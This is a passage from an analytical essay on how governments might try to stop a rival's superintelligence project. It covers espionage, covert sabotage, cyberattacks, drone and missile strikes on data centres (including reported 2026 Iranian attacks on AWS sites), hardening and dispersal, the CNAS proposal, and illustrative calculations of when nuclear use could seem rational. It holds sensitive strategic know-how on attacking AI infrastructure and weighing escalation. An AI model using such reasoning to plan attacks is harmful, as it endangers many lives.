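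A government can use espionage to find out whether there is anything to stop. It can also steal the model weights or the training method, which would leave it less reason to attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centres as "likely tempting targets" for China and Russia. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The brothers say they learned of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. Their account is second-hand, but it would be surprising if nobody had tried. Governments rarely fight over spying, since nearly all of them do it.

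A state could try to sabotage the project covertly, so that it fails without anyone noticing an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine insiders or hackers quietly degrading the training so that the finished model disappoints, and compare this to Stuxnet. Ordinary faults would give a saboteur some cover. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. But Meta's engineers had planned for faults and kept the training going more than 90% of the time. Sabotage that looks like a normal breakdown may therefore delay the project very little, and more ambitious sabotage is harder to hide. The Harris brothers heard of an attack that would have shut an AI data centre for months if it had succeeded.

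Tampering might leave the leading state with a system that is nearly as powerful but less predictable, which is a particular drawback for a trailing state that fears loss of control.

An overt cyberattack visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply. The damage is usually easier to repair than bomb damage, and the attacker can still deny responsibility. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks such attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Some experimental evidence supports this. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack, even when they thought the two were about equally serious. However, they surveyed ordinary citizens, and a president or a Politburo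 might react differently to an attack on a project it considered vital.

A kinetic attack destroys chips and buildings and probably kills people. The attacker cannot undo it or pass it off as an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because less drastic steps would be enough. A rival could also start broader hostilities to put pressure on the leading state elsewhere. For example, China could blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, though this would also hurt China's own supply. By then China and the leading state would be at war or very close to it.

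### Why governments usually start low

The most obvious reason force usually comes last is that it risks much greater losses. A failed cyber operation wastes some money and a few years of preparation, while a war with a nuclear power could destroy the attacker's cities.

Deniability gives both governments a way to avoid a fight. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft in the Korean War. American officials knew but kept quiet, because publicity would have brought pressure to retaliate. Syria's silence after Israel bombed its reactor also helped avoid a fight. Deniability might work less well for attacks on AI projects, because private companies own the targets. In 2023 the American securities regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose cyberattacks within four business days of judging them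 material, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. A president who wanted to overlook an attack on a large technology company might not be able to keep it secret for long.

Reversibility matters because a government could be wrong about its rival's progress. It can lift export controls if it later learns that the rival's project was making no progress, but if it has bombed the rival's data centres, it may have started a needless war. The less certain a government is that superintelligence is close, the more it should value steps it can reverse.

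The higher steps also depend on intelligence from the lower ones. An attacker has to know which sites matter, what stage the work has reached and whether there are copies elsewhere. A government may therefore begin with spying because it does not yet know enough to do anything else, rather than because it has chosen restraint.

A government that has tried talks and sanctions first will find it easier to win support for force at home and abroad. Foreign support matters more to the United States than to China, because the United States would want to use allied bases in Asia for any strike on China, and its allies there would be obvious targets for retaliation. China relies less on allies, but would still want other countries to keep trading with it after it used force.

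Finally, a milder first step gives the target time to back down. In October 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The general in charge of the strike plans told Kennedy that bombing would destroy at best about 90% of the missiles the Americans had found. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev several days to think and kept an air strike available if he refused to remove the missiles.

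Covert action gives the leading state no reason to offer concessions if it doesn't know that anyone is attacking its project. Sabotage may delay the project, but a government that wants its rival to agree to stop has to make a demand, and then both sides have to worry about losing face.

### Why a government might skip steps

Kennedy's advisers also had reasons to bomb at once. Every day of talking gave Soviet crews more time to get the missiles ready to fire, and an announcement would warn them. A government facing an intelligence explosion would hear the same arguments, probably with less time to consider them.

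Covert action is especially hard to hurry. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied cyberattacks on Ukraine, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that speed, intensity and control work against each other. A team that hurries is more likely to achieve little or to cause unintended damage. A trailing state that is not already inside its rival's networks may therefore have to choose between diplomacy, which is too slow, and bombing.

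Trying a less forceful measure first may also warn the target if it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing at once has a 60% chance of stopping the project and sabotage has a 30% chance. If the trailing state tries sabotage first and bombs only if that fails, the warning could reduce the bombing's chance of success below 60%.

| Plan | Chance of stopping the project | Chance that the state bombs |
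| --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb at once | 60% | 100% |
| Sabotage first, target notices nothing | 72% | 70% |
| Sabotage first, target hardens and halves the chance that bombing works | 51% | 70% |
| Sabotage first, project finishes before the state can bomb | 30% | 0% |

Trying sabotage before bombing is better in every way if a failed attempt goes unnoticed. If the target notices and hardens its sites, the trailing state's overall chance of success is nine percentage points lower than if it had bombed at once, but it is less likely to have to bomb at all. If one bombing in five leads to a major war, trying sabotage first lowers the chance of that war from 20% to 14%. A government that fears war more than superintelligence would accept the lower chance of success, but one convinced that superintelligence means its destruction might not. Trying sabotage first is at least as likely to succeed as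 bombing at once if the later bombing keeps at least a 43% chance of working.

A government might also skip a step that has already failed. Israel had tried both diplomacy and sabotage by the time it bombed Osirak. If a trailing state has spent years on sanctions and spying and its rival is still pulling ahead, it is unlikely to start again with a diplomatic protest.

Measures short of force are not always safe. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia, and Japan's leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out. A leading state is in a better position than Japan was, since delay favours it, but export controls could push a trailing state towards force if they closed off its only peaceful way of catching up. China might be in that position if the United States were about to build superintelligence.

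Governments generally prefer to try diplomacy first, then covert action, then force, but that order is a less reliable prediction for a crisis that lasts a few weeks. They can also take several of these steps at once, so the order is less reassuring than it might seem. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before a round of talks was due, and a country in Iran's position can now hardly treat an invitation to negotiate as a sign that no attack is coming.

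### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence about how well a commercial data centre would survive a military attack. On March 1 that year, Iranian drones damaged three sites run by Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud-computing company. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that the third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage.

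Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write in an essay for the Modern War Institute that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, to be legitimate targets.

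Recovery took much longer than Amazon expected. On April 30, the company said it would need several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, it told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

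AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres set far enough apart that a fire or flood should not disable more than one zone. This protects against accidents, but an attacker can target several zones on the same day. The damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

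Most of the data survived. Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The customers who suffered most had kept everything in one place. A company with a model worth billions of dollars would surely keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so an attack like this one would interrupt its work without erasing the model.

These attacks are only a limited guide to a strike on a superintelligence project. Iran wanted to punish Amazon and the Gulf states, not to stop anyone's AI research, and the sites were ordinary cloud facilities. The drones were also not the only reason recovery took so long. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site again months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and a company has little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone. A government that thought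 its survival depended on the work would rebuild faster. Still, a few cheap drones put three sites belonging to one of the world's richest companies out of normal operation for at least half a year.

### What sabotage and bombing could achieve

Large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses, so a rival can locate and measure a country's AI capability, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out. They are also getting bigger. Vogt and Kollars put a traditional data centre at about 20 megawatts and mention an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, 550 times as large. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls data centres costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, because a power or cooling failure can stop thousands of undamaged chips from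 working.

American and Chinese sites are harder to reach than the ones in the Gulf. Vogt and Kollars think being inside national borders protects these sites from all but the most aggressive attacks. The United States has stealth bombers and long-range cruise missiles that could reach many Chinese sites, though they would have to get past heavy air defences. China has far fewer conventional weapons that could hit the American interior, so it would have more reason to rely on cyberattacks and saboteurs if it were the trailing state.

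If an attack got through and destroyed every chip in the leading project, the leading state could take replacements from the country's other users. If the project used a fifth of the country's AI chips, for example, the government would need only a quarter of the rest. The other users would suffer, since spare capacity is scarce, but a government at war can order companies to give up their chips. To stop the project for long, the attacker would have to destroy most of the country's large data centres, which would look like a general attack on its economy.

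Engineers could move the work to other sites, but not easily. Training needs fast connections between chips, so spreading a run across distant buildings slows it down. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres. Companies can also set up new sites quickly if they have the chips. Elon Musk's company xAI said it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Recovery could be much slower after a wide attack, because many companies would need the same scarce equipment at once.

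Bombing would also leave behind any copies of the weights and the knowledge of how to build the system. It therefore works best early, before the leading state has a trained model to copy.

But a trailing state has the least evidence at that stage. By the time it knows the system works, the leading state might already be using the system for defence.

Covert sabotage can sometimes delay a project longer than bombing. A company whose data centre has burned down can start rebuilding right away, but one that does not know why its model keeps performing poorly may spend months looking for a flaw in its own methods. The saboteur, however, has to escape the notice of a company that watches its training closely, and may never find out whether the attack worked.

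### Hardening and dispersal

The leading state can make its sites harder to destroy, and the UAE is already considering how to do this. It had planned a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. The site's location was not publicly known, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video showing it on a map, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Officials will now probably spread most of the project over several places, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

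They are also considering building some of the data centres underground, with the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The new plans include jamming equipment and interceptors for missiles and drones, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how much time they would add.

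Companies have already put data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but a gigawatt site would be harder to put underground. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the site would have to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. It would also still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface. Brookings warns that hardening is expensive and may not protect a site against long attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or against disruption of its power supply. Burying the chips may therefore save them, which is useful because they are harder to replace than transformers, but an attack could still stop them running and delay the project.

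The attacker would need heavier weapons to destroy a buried site. Few countries have conventional bombs that can reach a facility as deep as Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. A state without them would have to settle for cutting off the site's power or look for another way to stop it.

Spreading the work over more sites can help protect it even if some sites are weak, because an attacker has to find and hit more targets. Some sites are then more likely to survive, and the attack looks more like the start of a war. But each site needs its own guards, power connection and trusted staff, and a saboteur has more places to try. A company that wants to make spying difficult may prefer one well-guarded building, even though it is an easier target for missiles.

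Companies in a race also have little reason to delay a data centre in order to harden it. The first gigawatt of the Emirati project will go ahead mostly as planned, with some protection against attack from the air. An American or Chinese company that feared losing its lead would probably do the same, and leave heavier fortification for later. That could create a dangerous period, because a trailing state that sees its rival's next data centre will be inside a mountain has a reason to attack before the move. Hardening may therefore make an attack more attractive until the work is finished, even though it makes one less attractive afterwards.

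### The CNAS proposal and its critics

Jacob Stokes considers most of these steps as options for the United States in case China reaches AGI first. He is the deputy director of the Indo-Pacific security programme at CNAS and worked on national security in the Obama administration. His August 2026 report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases show when each kind of intervention would make sense.

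If China were on the cusp of AGI, Stokes thinks the United States could try to stop it with diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. He thinks China might surprise Washington with a breakthrough, and mentions its progress in robotics. If China already had AGI, he thinks the United States should prepare to steal or reverse engineer it. He argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify this legally and morally, but admits that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets.

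Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com. He notes that bombing data centres would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before. The Korean War supports his point, since President Truman refused to let American aircraft bomb bases in China even while American and Chinese troops were killing each other in Korea.

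The report calls for the exercise on intervention, better ways of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and diplomatic channels with China and with allies, but it does not recommend a strike. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn how the weapons worked before they could decide what to do about them. The Star reported his remarks in *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

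William Hartung, the arms analyst who called the idea reckless, warned in the same article that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers, which Stokes accepts. He also objected to bombing data centres over "how they might or might not be used in the future". This objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the strike goes perfectly and China does not retaliate. The United States would still be killing people because of a prediction about software, since a data centre is not a weapon.

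Wilkins, who is more sarcastic, misrepresents the report as a plan to "simply bomb" China's data centres and wrongly says it assumes that AGI is inevitable. Stokes considers a world in which AGI is close or already exists, without judging whether that will happen. But Wilkins has a point about how such a proposal sounds. Most people who heard about the report will have seen headlines about military strikes rather than the recommendation to hold an exercise.

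The main disagreement is whether planning makes a strike more or less likely. Planning could help because a president who first hears about these options during a crisis might choose badly, and an exercise might convince officials that bombing would achieve too little to be worth the danger. But officials who have a plan may be more tempted to use it, and China will prepare for an attack that Americans discuss in public. Stokes's proposal is most useful if officials in the exercise are free to conclude that nothing is worth bombing. The tracking he recommends could also give Washington much of the information it needs, and would help as much in negotiations with China as in choosing targets.

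## Whether a state would choose to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons

The most forceful options Stokes lists for the United States are conventional strikes. No government is known to have threatened a nuclear attack on an AI project, and even people who would use force against AI rarely propose one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre from the air and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons.

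### The case for deliberate use

According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the United States and China are in a "suicide region", where each knows that AGI is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. No company would sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but the essay argues that a government would take that chance with AGI to avoid certain defeat, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gains supremacy. The essay is about why states would rush to release an unfinished AGI, and does not propose war. Still, a government that would accept a 50% chance of extinction to avoid losing the race might accept similar odds in a nuclear war.

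*AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates scientific research and one country pulls far ahead. A country falling behind might think it had "no better option" than to start a war while it could still retaliate.

The essay separates cases where no peaceful arrangement would suit everyone from cases where one exists but leaders fail to find it. Leaders might fail because events move too fast for them to understand, or because national pride makes them refuse to share control. Dictators who expect AI to keep them in power might also stop caring that nuclear war is unpopular. Most people would be morally averse to starting a nuclear war, but the essay warns against counting on that.

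The case for using nuclear weapons is strongest for a nuclear-armed government that believes a rival will have a superintelligence within weeks and will use it to conquer or kill its people. In this scenario, diplomacy and sabotage have failed, and the computers that matter are inside a mountain, out of reach of the government's conventional bombs. The government also expects its nuclear deterrent to stop working once the rival's system is ready. Retaliation for a nuclear attack would be terrible, but some of its people might survive, and it sees less hope in waiting. If all of these beliefs were true, it would be hard to call the decision to attack irrational.

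### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows what the government would have to believe to choose a strike. Suppose it cares only about avoiding ruin, which could come from the superintelligence or from nuclear retaliation. Let *s* be the chance that waiting ends in ruin, *q* the chance that a strike stops the project, and *r* the chance that the strike brings ruinous retaliation.

If the government waits, it avoids ruin with probability 1 − *s*. If it strikes, it avoids ruinous retaliation with probability 1 − *r*. After a strike, it avoids ruin from the superintelligence with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*s*, because the strike fails to stop the project with probability 1 − *q*, and the superintelligence then brings ruin with probability *s*. If the two dangers are independent, the government avoids both with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *q*)*s*).

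Each entry is the state's chance of avoiding ruin. The numbers are invented. A conventional strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of provoking ruinous retaliation. For a nuclear strike, those chances are 70% and 80%. The last column shows a conventional strike on a project so well protected that the chance of stopping it is only 5%.

| Chance that waiting ends in ruin | Wait | Nuclear strike | Conventional strike | Conventional strike, well-protected project |
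| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 19% | 86% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 68% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% | 54% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 47% | 9% |

A conventional strike is better than a nuclear one however likely ruin is, and better than waiting if waiting carries more than about an 18% chance of ruin. A nuclear strike is better than waiting only if that chance is above about 85%, and even then the government would do better to use conventional weapons if they had a reasonable chance of working.

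If waiting carries a 95% chance of ruin, the nuclear strike is the best choice only if the conventional strike has less than about an 11% chance of stopping the project. If that chance is 5%, the state has a 14.3% chance of avoiding ruin with the nuclear strike, 8.8% with the conventional strike and 5% by waiting. Even for a terrified government, then, a nuclear strike is the best choice only if it also believes that a conventional strike is very unlikely to stop the project.

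A government that had bombed the project and failed to stop it would know that its conventional weapons did not work, and would fear the superintelligence as much as before. It might then have to choose between waiting, at 5%, and a nuclear strike, at 14%. Deliberate nuclear use is therefore more likely after a failed conventional attack than as a first move.

### How likely the conditions are

Few governments are likely to put the chance of ruin from waiting above 85%. They would have to be confident that the system will work, that it will give its owner or the AI itself overwhelming power, and that this power will be used against them. If a government gives each of these a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about 73%, still below 85%. Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone could reach a higher figure, but no nuclear power appears to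 hold that view.

The calculation also assumes that domination is as bad as nuclear destruction, and most people would disagree. Suppose a government counts nuclear ruin as 0, continued independence as 1, and life under a dominant rival as something in between. If the chance of domination is 95%, waiting is better than the nuclear strike when life under the rival is worth more than about 0.1. Japan's government surrendered in 1945 to an enemy it had spent years describing as a threat to the nation's existence, and most Japanese were soon much better off than they had been during the war. A leader might rate life under the rival much lower than the public does, since the leader could lose power, freedom or life. That makes nuclear use more likely if one person can order it and expects to fall with the regime.

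A government that fears human extinction has no such middle outcome, but it needs the strike to stop every country's work on superintelligence. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers whether a nuclear war might be good because it would prevent a worse disaster, and finds this unlikely. Such a war would probably not kill nearly everyone or destroy most technological knowledge. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution. A 70% chance that a nuclear strike stops the project is therefore a generous estimate if "stop" means more than delay.

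The chance of ruinous retaliation is harder to estimate because nobody has attacked a nuclear power with nuclear weapons. That chance also depends heavily on how the attacker uses the weapons.

### Different ways of using nuclear weapons

A disarming first strike would leave the attacker free to stop the AI project afterwards, but neither China nor the United States could count on destroying all of the other's nuclear weapons. Such a strike would also kill a huge number of people, but would not damage the project unless the attacker also hit the data centres.

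A limited nuclear strike on one buried site is easier to imagine. Nuclear weapons have an obvious military advantage only against such a site, because conventional bombs can wreck a data centre on the surface. The attacker might hope that the leading state would see the strike as an attack on one facility and limit its reply. Suppose this reduces the chance of ruinous retaliation from 80% to 40%, and the site's protection reduces the conventional strike's chance of success to 30%. If waiting carries a 95% chance of ruin, the nuclear strike then gives the attacker a 43% chance of avoiding ruin, compared with 30% for the conventional one. A government that believed a nuclear war would stay limited could therefore start one in circumstances much less extreme than those in the table.

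But the attacker would have to be right about the retaliation and about what it was hitting. A strike on one mountain would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. If that lowers the chance of stopping the project from 70% to 50%, the attacker's chance of avoiding ruin falls to about 32%, which is hardly better than with conventional weapons. A strike on a remote site could also cause widespread harm. In 2005 the US National Research Council concluded that nuclear weapons designed to burrow into the ground before exploding could not go deep enough to contain the fallout. It estimated that an attack in a thinly populated area might kill from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people, depending on the weapon's power and the wind.

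A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. In July 1962, an American test some 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation disabled several satellites. An attacker might see such an explosion as a restrained option because it would kill few people directly. Its effects are uncertain, but the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, estimated in 2019 that one explosion could black out several US states, though not the whole country. The blackout would also hit hospitals and water supplies, and the damage to satellites would affect every country that uses them. The leading state might think the attacker was trying to blind it before a larger nuclear attack, and respond with a large nuclear strike of its own.

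A trailing state could also threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the project stopped. Making the threat requires little at first and might frighten the leading state's public or investors, but such threats have a poor record. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear powers are no better than other countries at forcing opponents to give something up. A nuclear threat to stop a computing project is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would risk the attacker's own destruction.

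The trailing state could try to solve this by making war more likely without starting it, for example by dispersing missile launchers or putting bombers on alert. Each side would then wait for the other to back down. If "use" includes threats, this is the most plausible deliberate use of nuclear weapons in an AI crisis. It is dangerous because neither government would fully control what happened next.

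### Why biological and chemical weapons suit this aim badly

Chemical and biological weapons harm people, not chips, power lines or model weights, and a data centre needs few people to keep it running. An attack on the researchers would do more damage, but they work in several cities and can work from home. Killing them would also achieve less as AI systems take over more of the research, and might barely slow a project that was already close to superintelligence.

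Biological weapons also act slowly, which matters when the attacker has only weeks to act. A contagious disease could reach the attacker's own population and allies, while a non-contagious one would have to infect a great many people separately to have much effect on a national AI programme. Neither gives the attacker much control over who dies. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that bioweapons could become even more worrying than nuclear weapons in an all-out war, but the amount of harm they could do does not make them a good way to stop a project.

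Biological and chemical weapons are also poor tools for making threats. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the treaties that ban them, so a government that threatened to use them would be admitting to an illegal programme. The British government says Russia used a nerve agent to try to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018. This suggests that a state might poison a few important scientists, but that would be an assassination, which it could also carry out with a gun or a bomb.

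A biological or chemical attack could also bring nuclear retaliation. Russia's nuclear doctrine expressly allows a nuclear response to attacks with other weapons of mass destruction. An attacker would therefore run much of the same risk as if it had used nuclear weapons, with a smaller chance of stopping the project. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues discusses biological and chemical weapons mainly as a different kind of AI danger, because AGI could help terrorists and other small groups make them.

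### What Chinese, Russian and American policy allows

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its State Council Information Office repeated the promise in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years. This policy would forbid a Chinese nuclear strike on an American AI project unless the United States had used nuclear weapons first.

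Nobody can enforce China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and American officials have long doubted it. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China also says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires, while American intelligence agencies allege that it has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. More missiles are consistent with the promise, because a country that plans to strike only after it is attacked needs enough weapons for some to survive. But they would also give a future Chinese government more ways to break the promise. The promise is still some evidence that China would not strike first in a crisis in the near future. A military that has prepared for decades to strike second probably has few plans for a limited first strike, and a government facing an intelligence explosion would have little time to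 make them.

Russia loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024, when President Putin approved the current doctrine, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, as the Belfer Center's comparison of the two texts shows.

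Russia might well see an American superintelligence as a critical threat to its sovereignty, but the doctrine refers to aggression with conventional weapons, which does not include training a model. A condition that fits better covers hostile action against important state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. It could apply if an AI began to break into Russian command systems, but by then Russia would be responding to an attack rather than preventing one.

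Russia has acted more cautiously than it has spoken. It changed its nuclear doctrine after warning that letting Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia would alter the nature of the conflict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The United States allowed the strikes anyway, and Russia responded by firing a new missile at Ukraine without a nuclear warhead. This is only modest evidence of how a state would act in a superintelligence crisis, because Russia had far less at stake than it would if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent.

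The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2022 policy review, it said it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. Under that wording, a president could decide that a Chinese superintelligence qualifies. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, said that this declared policy would stay the same. They also said that a review would recommend more options for limited nuclear war (Arms Control Association, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026).

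Colby wants nuclear options that a president could rationally use without setting off uncontrollable escalation. He argues that threatening an enormous attack is not credible when American stakes are limited, because a president would probably refuse to carry it out. His approach would probably require more tactical weapons. The United States already has a guided nuclear bomb and a low-yield submarine warhead, and the navy plans to add a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. Colby and Correll said little about whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or for responding to one.

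The review might make a disarming first strike less likely. NBC News reported that it would put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to stop an enemy from retaliating effectively. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes this change as a possible way to avoid a larger arms race with Russia and China. Colby has also said that neither the United States nor China will be able to "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. An official who believes that has less reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence, or to expect an American one to secure dominance.

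But more limited options could make the strike on a buried site look more practical. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Brett Wilkins, 2026) reports that Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon in November to drop the plans, warning that leaders may see low-yield weapons as more "usable". The senators called such weapons a "gateway drug" to nuclear destruction. Correll says the aim is to make adversaries less willing to use their own tactical weapons. Both effects are possible, but the senators' worry seems more relevant to an AI crisis, where the question is whether a president would fire first at a country that had not used nuclear weapons.

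Governments write these documents partly to influence other countries, so they are weak evidence of what a frightened leader would do. They matter more for the weapons and plans that result from them. None of the three policies lists a rival's AI project as grounds for nuclear use.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because nuclear powers have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition developed after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leaders came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and to believe that a civilised country does not use them first.

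Tannenwald looked for evidence of a nuclear taboo in records of American decisions, mainly about Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo, because they had little reason to complain about a restraint that did not exist. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed privately that they would somehow have to destroy it. Tannenwald argues that by 1991 most American leaders had accepted the taboo themselves and barely considered nuclear options.

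Other scholars think practical reasons explain much of the restraint. T. V. Paul prefers to call it a tradition, which leaders follow partly because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and encourage others to do the same. Nuclear weapons have also often been less useful than they seem. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, had his staff study how many would be needed against Iraq's army, and later wrote that seriously damaging even one armoured division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number.

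These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI project. If leaders hold back because they find nuclear weapons abhorrent, a strike on a remote mountain is nearly as unthinkable as a strike on a city. If they hold back because the weapons have not been useful, a buried data centre could be the first target against which they are useful. More accurate weapons with smaller explosions would weaken both kinds of restraint, because they could destroy the target while killing fewer people.

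The taboo has rarely been tested when a government thought its country might disappear. The closest case may be Israel in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise. According to Arnan Azaryahu, an adviser who was present, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Her refusal is only slightly encouraging, because the account is one man's recollection decades later, and Israel soon began to win the war.

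### What survey experiments found

Surveys of the American public give little support to the idea of a nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a fictional news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon to use against the United States. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the expected number of civilian deaths was the same. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of working, and only the conventional strike's chance varied. When that was also 90%, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. This share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and to about 51% when it was 45%.

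The respondents faced nearly the same choice as the government in the illustrative comparison, but they switched to nuclear weapons much sooner. Under the formula, this is because Al-Qaeda could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two strikes therefore carried about the same risk to the United States, and the one more likely to work was the better choice. The experiment suggests that many people would not add a large moral penalty for using nuclear weapons, but it did not test how they would react to the prospect of losing their own cities.

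In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether Americans would still approve of a nuclear strike if it killed many more civilians. Their July 2015 survey described a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The president could either send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 of them, or try to end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About 60% of respondents said they would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. Sagan told a Harvard audience that it was politically very significant that support did not drop (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

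People approve of a president's decision more readily than they would choose it themselves. When Sagan and Valentino asked which option people preferred, about 56% chose the nuclear strike if it would cause 100,000 deaths and 48% if it would cause 2 million, so the higher death toll made some difference. Whether the weapon was nuclear may not have mattered most, since even more people approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. Many supporters also said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). People in one country could just as easily blame another country's engineers for building a superintelligence.

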